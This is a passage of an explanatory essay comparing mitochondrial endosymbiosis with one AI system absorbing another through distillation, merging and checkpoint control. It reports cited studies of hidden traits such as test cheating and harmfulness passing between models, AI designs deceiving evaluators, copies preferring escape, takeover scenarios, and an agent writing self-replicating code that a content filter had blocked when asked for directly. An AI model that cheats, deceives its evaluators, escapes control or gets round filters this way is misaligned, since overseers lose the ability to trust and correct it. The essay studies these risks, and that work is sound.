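The finished model processed images without the encoder. To see what it had lost, the team compared it with a conventional model built from the same language model and the same encoder. On these tests, higher scores are better:

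| Test | With separate encoder | After absorbing it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 82.3 | 76.0 |
| Reading text in images (TextVQA) | 59.2 | 56.3 |
| Saying whether an object is present (POPE) | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 63.7 | 65.6 |
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 35.3 | 32.2 |

The absorbed version came close to the conventional model on most tests. Learning from the encoder clearly helped, as the average score on eight tests was 55.6 when the adapters learned from every layer of the encoder and 50.7 when the same adapters were trained without it. The absorbed version needed far more images, about 30 million in its main round of training compared with 558,000 for the conventional model. It was also noticeably worse at recognising celebrities, landmarks, artworks and film posters, which the team attributes to gaps in the training data.

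This is the closest of the three methods to gene transfer, because a large model takes over a function that a smaller partner used to perform for it. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2024) made only part of this transfer in *Elevating Visual Perception in Multimodal LLMs with Visual Embedding Distillation*. They trained a language model to reproduce information from several vision encoders but kept one encoder in the finished system.

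### Do unwanted traits come along?

A stronger system might benefit from gaining a weaker one's abilities without its preferences or faults. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this separation can fail unexpectedly, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. After training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

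Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Their mathematical explanation was that if both models start from the same weights, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the favourite-animal test doesn't show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or merely the concept of the animal.

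Later experiments found that a teacher can pass on much more than a favourite animal this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

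Abilities can pass through unrelated text too. One teacher model in Dubiński and colleagues' study had learned to count letters, and a student model trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27% to 60% accuracy at letter counting. The teacher scored 95%, so the transfer was far from complete.

Harmful behaviour also spreads when the teacher writes nothing for the student to read. Askin and colleagues started with teachers that gave harmful answers to 83% of test questions on average, and students that did so about 7% of the time. They trained the students on harmless prompts, using each of the three versions of distillation. The students' rate of harmful answers rose to 58% when they copied the teacher's filtered answers, 72% when they matched all its probabilities, and 67% when the teacher only scored what they wrote. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the rate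 was between 25% and 32%. Training with a well-behaved teacher also restored good behaviour in misbehaving students almost completely.

How much teacher and student must share is now clearer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred animal preferences through number sequences between small models with different histories. They counted the students that favoured the animal more than every control student, and measured how much its probability had risen:

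| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The effect is also unreliable. Nief and colleagues found that it often disappeared when they changed the student's standing instructions or trained all its weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all of a model's weights, so Nief and colleagues went too far in concluding that it was a by-product of adapters.

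Two competing AI systems would probably have different base models, so the weaker one's hidden traits would be less likely to survive distillation through numbers. Distillation through ordinary text may transfer more of them. Tang and colleagues cite two other groups that transferred preferences between model families using text with open references to the preference filtered out.

Merging can also spread faults. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that popular merging methods passed on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. How much of a fault survives depends heavily on the other model. Zhou and Rodolà used models that had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical or financial advice. Merging two of them preserved 83% to 96% of that harmfulness, but merging one in equal parts with a harmless model left 1% or less.

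The harmless partner was less effective against the specific fault the model had learned in training. In one case, when the harmless partner made up 40% of the mix, 10% of the broad harmfulness remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. A developer who tested only for broad harmfulness could wrongly conclude that the merger had made the model safe. Merging can also weaken good traits. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging safety-trained models with their base versions lowered their scores on avoiding toxic text to about the base models' level.

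### Why copying alone binds nothing

Distillation leaves the teacher, here the weaker model, unchanged. Even if the stronger model learns everything the weaker one can do, the weaker one can still run on its own and work with other systems. Merging also produces a new set of weights without erasing the old ones. *Vision as LoRA* removes the vision encoder from its finished model, but anyone with a copy of the encoder can still attach it to another model.

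Moving a gene to the host likewise makes the mitochondrion dependent only once it has lost its own copy. A full AI equivalent would therefore require transferring the ability and then deleting the original and every backup, because one intact backup would be enough to make the weaker model independent again.

However, mitochondria lost genes one at a time and kept working. Deleting an entire AI model would not make it dependent, because nothing would remain to depend on anything. To bind a model in the way a mitochondrion is bound, its partner would have to remove a part that the model needs and supply that part's function from outside. For example, the stronger system could delete the weaker one's first few layers, along with every complete copy, and do those layers' calculations itself. The possible outcomes compare as follows:

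| After the transfer | State of the weaker model | Nearest case in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| The original stays intact | Independent | A gene working in both nucleus and mitochondrion |
| A necessary part exists only in the stronger system | Running but dependent | The mitochondrion today |
| The original and all backups are gone | No longer exists | The oxymonads, which lost the organelle |

None of the three methods produces the middle outcome by itself. Attaching a vision encoder comes closest, because the encoder's output is of little use without something to interpret it. But the encoder keeps all its weights and can work with a different language model.

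### Who could verify a deletion?

Biologists can read mitochondrial DNA to confirm that a gene has been lost, and the loss is usually permanent. Deleting an AI model's weights may not be permanent, because the weights are a file, and a forgotten copy works as well as the original however long it has been stored.

Suppose a developer says that ten servers hold all the copies of the model's weights, and an inspector watches the developer erase every one. The inspector still doesn't know whether there was another copy elsewhere. To rule that out, the inspector would need a complete record of everywhere the weights had been since training, and a reason to trust it. The developer is best placed to provide that record, but may also have the strongest motive to keep a copy. If the developer ever released the weights to the public, nobody could verify that every copy was gone.

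The stronger AI system would have the same difficulty with any computers it didn't know about. Even deleting every copy of the weights might not be enough, because anyone who had saved the weaker model's outputs could train a new model on them. The distillation experiments suggest that the new model would usually be an incomplete copy, but it might still recover some of the weaker model's abilities and, if both started from the same base model, some of its hidden traits.

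### Would the stronger model still need the weaker one?

Moving a gene to the nucleus gave the host control of it, but the protein it encoded still had to work in the mitochondrion, so the host still needed the organelle. When a stronger AI model learns an ability from a weaker one, it can perform the task without the weaker model. A successful transfer therefore removes the reason to keep the weaker model.

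If the transfer is incomplete, there is still some reason to keep the weaker model. The student that learned to count letters still did much worse than its teacher, and the language model that absorbed a vision encoder was worse at recognising landmarks and artworks. A small specialist may also need less computing power for a narrow task than a large general model. For vision, though, absorption uses less computing power than keeping a separate encoder, because the adapters add almost no computation once they are part of the language model's weights.

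The stronger model may even learn the ability without using the weaker one. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measured how much models use the arrangement of an image, which they need to read text in it. The researchers shuffled pieces of document images and recorded how much worse each model became at predicting the accompanying text. Shuffling worsened predictions by 0.65 to 0.82 units for recent models with a vision encoder, but by only 0.04 to 0.07 for small models the researchers had trained without one, so a ready-made encoder gave a large advantage early on.

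That advantage had mostly disappeared in larger models with more training. Gemma 4 12B and two other families of models without encoders scored between 0.53 and 0.76, overlapping the range for models with encoders. Ge and colleagues could not isolate the cause, but suggest that starting from a trained language model, using more images with text, and training in stages may all have helped. A weaker system with a useful speciality could therefore become unnecessary even if it did not share its abilities, provided the stronger system could learn them from other data.

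## Control over copying and succession in an absorbed AI system

A stronger AI system that keeps a weaker one running still has to decide how many copies to run, which version they start from and what eventually replaces them. For mitochondria, inheritance from one parent and the host cell's control of replication determine much the same things. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, drew on mitochondrial inheritance to ask how AI devices should pass from parent to child. Extending the comparison to one AI system inside another is an inference.

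Inheritance rules and host control matter in the cell because copies of mitochondrial DNA compete. A selfish variant spreads if it differs from the other copies, passes the difference on and multiplies faster because of it. If any of these conditions is missing, natural selection cannot favour one copy over another, and the two mechanisms have no conflict to suppress.

### When AI copies would compete

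Suppose the stronger system runs 1,000 identical copies of the weaker one and replaces them every week. Even if it made 900 of the new copies from a single old one, the new thousand would be identical to the old. An AI model that only copies its own weights can therefore multiply but not evolve, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*.

Hintze built small language models that reproduce with errors. Each model wrote out a short program, and running the program trained a new model to write it out again. A mistake in the writing acted as a mutation. Over three generations, the models wrote 60 programs, of which 43 were exact copies and 17 no longer worked. Hintze then added comments, which a computer ignores, to the program so that some mistakes would be harmless. One altered program still worked, and the model it trained wrote 20 programs that all contained the same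 alteration.

Language models can therefore pass on variation, but the ones shown to do so had at most about 1.2 million weights. Hintze thinks large models cannot yet feasibly reproduce by teaching their offspring, for both technical and economic reasons. Selection also tends to lower mutation rates, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Unlike any organism's, an AI model's mutation rate can fall to zero.

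Copies of a large model would mostly differ because someone had trained them differently or let them keep learning as they worked. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) similarly argues that many AI models are single units with no natural source of heritable variation. But AI agents can now create variation themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the results.

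Whether copies of an absorbed system would evolve depends on how the stronger system runs them:

| How the stronger system runs the copies | Lasting differences? | Competition to be copied? | Selection among copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights that never change | No | Possibly | No |
| Copies learn as they work, but every new copy starts from the original | No | Possibly | No |
| Separately fine-tuned versions, each with a fixed share of computing power | Yes | No | No |
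| Separately fine-tuned versions, with more computing power for those that do better | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies learn as they work, and new copies start from the most successful ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Copies can also pass on information outside their weights. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about 10,000 of its agents, working in parallel, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow. Lo and Zhao recount that the agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on promising ones. They found the solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into a form a computer could check.

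In this search, the approaches to the problem competed and improved, which could happen even if every agent had the same weights. In an absorbed system, a bad habit could spread the same way through shared notes. This would resemble horizontal transmission, because a copy could pick up the habit from any other copy, not just the one it came from.

### Starting every copy from one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. If the stronger system started every copy of the weaker one from a single approved checkpoint, all the copies would descend from one source, much as an animal's mitochondria all come from its mother. This is the nearest AI counterpart of one-parent inheritance. Merging the weights of copies that had learned separately would be the counterpart of inheritance from both parents, and it could carry a fault from one line into another.

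Returning to the checkpoint is stricter than inheritance through mothers, because it also erases changes that have arisen since it was saved. Suppose 1% of copies have a change that makes them multiply 20% faster per round than the rest. Without resets, they would be the majority after 26 rounds. If the stronger system restarted every copy from the checkpoint every ten rounds, and the change reappeared in 1% of copies each time, copies with it would never exceed about 6% of the total.

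Resets remove a change only if the checkpoint doesn't contain it. If the stronger system updates the checkpoint from the copy that scored best, a rare change that raises scores could enter the checkpoint and reach every copy at the next reset. The stronger system would also have to clear any shared notes, or new copies could learn old behavior from them.

Relying on a single checkpoint also removes a safeguard. Under one-parent inheritance, families with healthier mitochondria can still replace families with harmful ones. If every copy of an AI system has the same fault, no healthier copies can take over, just as there were no unaffected flies to replace those with the defective mitochondrial genome. The stronger system could keep older checkpoints in reserve, but it would have to notice the fault before it could use them.

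Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed regular resets for emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do almost any mental work. Copies of one emulation would start with the same values but might come to want different things as their experiences diverged. To prevent this, each copy would accept deletion after a limited time, and a fresh copy of a tested saved state would replace it. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

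Resetting a copy erases whatever it has learned. For longer tasks, Shulman suggests saving a new state once an emulation has learned what the task requires, then starting further copies from that state. But each new saved state could also preserve a change in values, so saving new states often would require frequent testing.

A superorganism is made up of copies of one mind, so it resembles the related cells of an animal more than the union of an archaeon and a bacterium. Its members are also willing to be deleted, whereas Shulman expects copies that care about themselves to prefer escape. An absorbed AI system might share none of the stronger system's aims, so the stronger system could not rely on it to cooperate.

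Rainey infers from mitochondria that AI devices should probably also inherit from only one parent, because inheriting from both would invite conflict. This argument is persuasive only if the two parents' information would compete to be copied inside the child's device. If the device merely combined the two, neither could multiply at the other's expense, although they might still work badly together.

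### Who controls the copying?

The AI counterpart of the host cell's control over copying would be holding the absorbed system's weights, allocating its computing power, and having the authority to start, update or retire its copies.

Different parties could hold these powers. Suppose a company stores the only copy of the weaker system's weights, while the stronger system manages the computers. The stronger system could refuse to run the weaker one but could not give its weights to anyone else. The company could release a new version but could not run it without the stronger system's agreement. The stronger system would have control comparable to the host cell's only if it held all these powers.

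The absorbing AI system would have better control than a host cell in at least one respect. It could compare the weights of every copy it runs with the approved file and delete any that differ, whereas a cell can detect faults only at the level of whole mitochondria.

Hintze's experiment shows such control on a small scale. Each program ran in a closed environment without network access and could not start other processes or read other models' files, so no model could obtain its parent's weights directly. The content filter that Claude Opus 5.5's provider applied was less thorough. It blocked Hintze's direct request for a self-replicating program, but the same model, working as Hintze's coding agent, had written the study's own self-replicating programs.

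*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control AI reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, the three recommend keeping AI reproduction under complete, centralised human control. If a stronger AI system controlled the copying of a weaker one, the stronger system would take the role of breeder.

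A breeder with complete control over which variants reproduce can still favour the wrong ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. If deceiving the evaluators gets an AI more computing power than its real abilities alone would, evolution favours both ability and deception.

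Suppose one design scores 10, all from ability, and another scores 11, with 9 from ability and 2 from deception. If designs receive computing power in proportion to their scores, the less able one gets 10% more. A stronger AI system choosing between versions of a weaker one could make the same mistake. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of an evaluator's judgment.

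Objective criteria help only if they measure the right thing. Lo and Zhao prove that when the target of evaluation is wrong, generating more variants only leads to the wrong behaviour faster. Similarly, worms' response to poor respiration helps faulty mitochondrial DNA to multiply. An AI system would have the same problem if it started more copies of whichever version had the most unfinished work, because the slowest versions would multiply.

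### Persisting and reproducing

An AI system can last a long time without having offspring. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks it broadly describes today's large language models. Developers retrain a model and keep the improvements, but the models don't form a population in which some leave more descendants than others.

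If a stronger AI system absorbed a weaker one as a single component and updated it in place, it would not need one-parent inheritance or anything like it to prevent selfish copying. The weaker system would last as long as the stronger one kept it. If the stronger system instead sent out copies of the whole combination, and the most successful combinations produced the most new ones, both parts would share a reproductive fate, as a mitochondrion and its host do.

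Rainey asks whether people and AI could become one evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. In the 2023 paper, he imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents to their children's devices. People and devices would then reproduce together. The devices would depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection among the person-device pairs to make people depend on the devices too.

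Rainey supports this with an experiment in which researchers mixed red and green strains of one bacterium in 60 small wells. Every two days, they kept the 30 wells with the most even mix and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the wells still contained both strains. When the researchers chose wells at random instead, the green strain took over because it grew faster.

The experiment shows that a rule imposed from outside can keep two competing strains together. The researchers enforced the rule throughout, so we can't conclude that the strains would stay together without it. Rainey expects partners in such a system to evolve ties of their own, but this expectation rests mainly on mathematical models.

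In 2025, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg compared a possible union of people and AI to the origin of the eukaryotic cell. In one future they describe, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They also argue that it is hard to predict how adaptive such a transition would be, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

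Rainey (2026) warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the combined system does not depend on where its parts came from. Companies are one possible route to this outcome. They compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company put its routines, knowledge and training methods into a portable AI system, somebody could copy that system to a new site and recruit new people to work with it, creating a descendant company that resembled its parent.

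Rainey sets out the conditions for such a transition but does not predict one, as the Max Planck Society explains in *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, thinks it is still unclear how people and replicating AI lineages would come under this kind of selection. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more it would take for such a union to become a single mind. The same question arises for two AI systems, because copying them together would make them survive or disappear together but would not by itself combine their aims.

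### Do only endosymbiotic unions last?

According to a bolder argument, people and AI can coexist in the long run only in a union like endosymbiosis, where neither can survive without the other. On this view, people could not keep a far more capable AI enslaved or isolated forever, and they would lose all influence if it ruled them. If people and AI depended on each other, as mitochondria and their host cells do, each would have a reason to preserve the other.

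The biology does not support such a strong claim. Legumes renew their partnership with free-living rhizobia in every generation, while some endosymbioses have ended, as in oxymonads and cereal weevils. Endosymbiosis also looks more reliable than it is, because most known cases are the ones that survived.

A lasting union may not be good for both sides. If an AI kept people as the host cell kept the mitochondrion, they might have little say in their own future. The argument also assumes that the AI would stay dependent on people. Designers could require human approval before an AI moved money or used weapons, but an AI able to redesign itself might remove that requirement.

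AI systems might also unite only temporarily. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared this to slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then disperse. Millidge suggested that permanent unions could suffer from "mind cancer", in which some of their member minds start reproducing for themselves.

### Where the comparison with the cell breaks down

Mitochondria and their hosts adapted to each other through small, random mutations over very many generations. Harris notes that an advanced AI might instead design, in a single step, a successor that has little in common with it. Biological models of when symbionts become helpful or selfish assume gradual change, so their thresholds do not apply to AI.

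Lo and Zhao calculated how much directed change could speed up adaptation. Under natural selection alone, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt when the best behaviour starts out rare. Populations avoid this delay if their members pass on what they have learned. When learning works well enough, populations adapt fastest if their members also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

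Faster change does not necessarily bring steady improvement. In Harris's model, the success of self-designed systems can fall towards zero. But success settles at the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of "locked" copies of itself. An approved checkpoint could similarly preserve a working design while the search for a better one continues.

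AI systems can also look ahead, which natural selection cannot. A stronger AI system could test a new version of a weaker one and keep the old version if it foresaw damage. If it made a mistake anyway, it could restore the old version from a backup. But a backup held by someone else would let the weaker system continue outside the stronger one's control.

AI systems could also make explicit agreements, which cells cannot. Shulman describes how two superorganisms that distrust each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. Each team would include copies from both sides, and any member could alert the outside world to a violation. Regularly resetting the inspectors to saved states would stop them from passing on secrets they had learned. A weaker AI system could use such a team to check that the stronger one was running the number of copies it had promised. An alarm would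 not help, however, if nobody could act on it, which may be the case after a complete takeover.

The most important difference for the weaker system is that the stronger one could replace it deliberately, whereas the oxymonads acquired their substitute for mitochondria by chance. A stronger AI system could learn the weaker one's work or build a new component to do it, and its control over copying would make the switch easier.

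The main mechanisms in the cell compare with their AI counterparts as follows:

| Mechanism in the cell | What it needs | AI counterpart | How well the counterpart holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene loss and transfer | A host that takes over a function before the partner loses it | Moving an ability to the stronger system, then removing a necessary part from every copy of the weaker one | Poorly. Copying an ability leaves the original intact, and deleting the whole model leaves nothing to bind. |
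| Supply of proteins by the host | A partner that cannot work without them | Having the stronger system do some of the weaker one's essential calculations | Well in principle, but only while no complete copy exists elsewhere. |
| Inheritance from one parent | Variants that pass on their differences and could otherwise mix | Starting every copy from one approved checkpoint | Partly. It prevents mixing, but leaves no healthier line to take over if the checkpoint is faulty. Identical copies do not need it. |
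| Host control of copying | A partner that cannot copy itself without the host | Custody of weights, allocation of computing power, and authority to start, update or retire copies | Closely, if one system holds all these powers and no copies exist elsewhere. |
| Destruction of failing mitochondria | A signal that separates failing mitochondria from healthy ones | Testing versions and retiring those that fail | Potentially better than in the cell, unless versions can deceive the tests. |
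| Selection among hosts | Many hosts that reproduce together with their partners | Competition among copies of the combined system | Poorly for a single system that is updated in place, better if varied combinations compete to be copied. |
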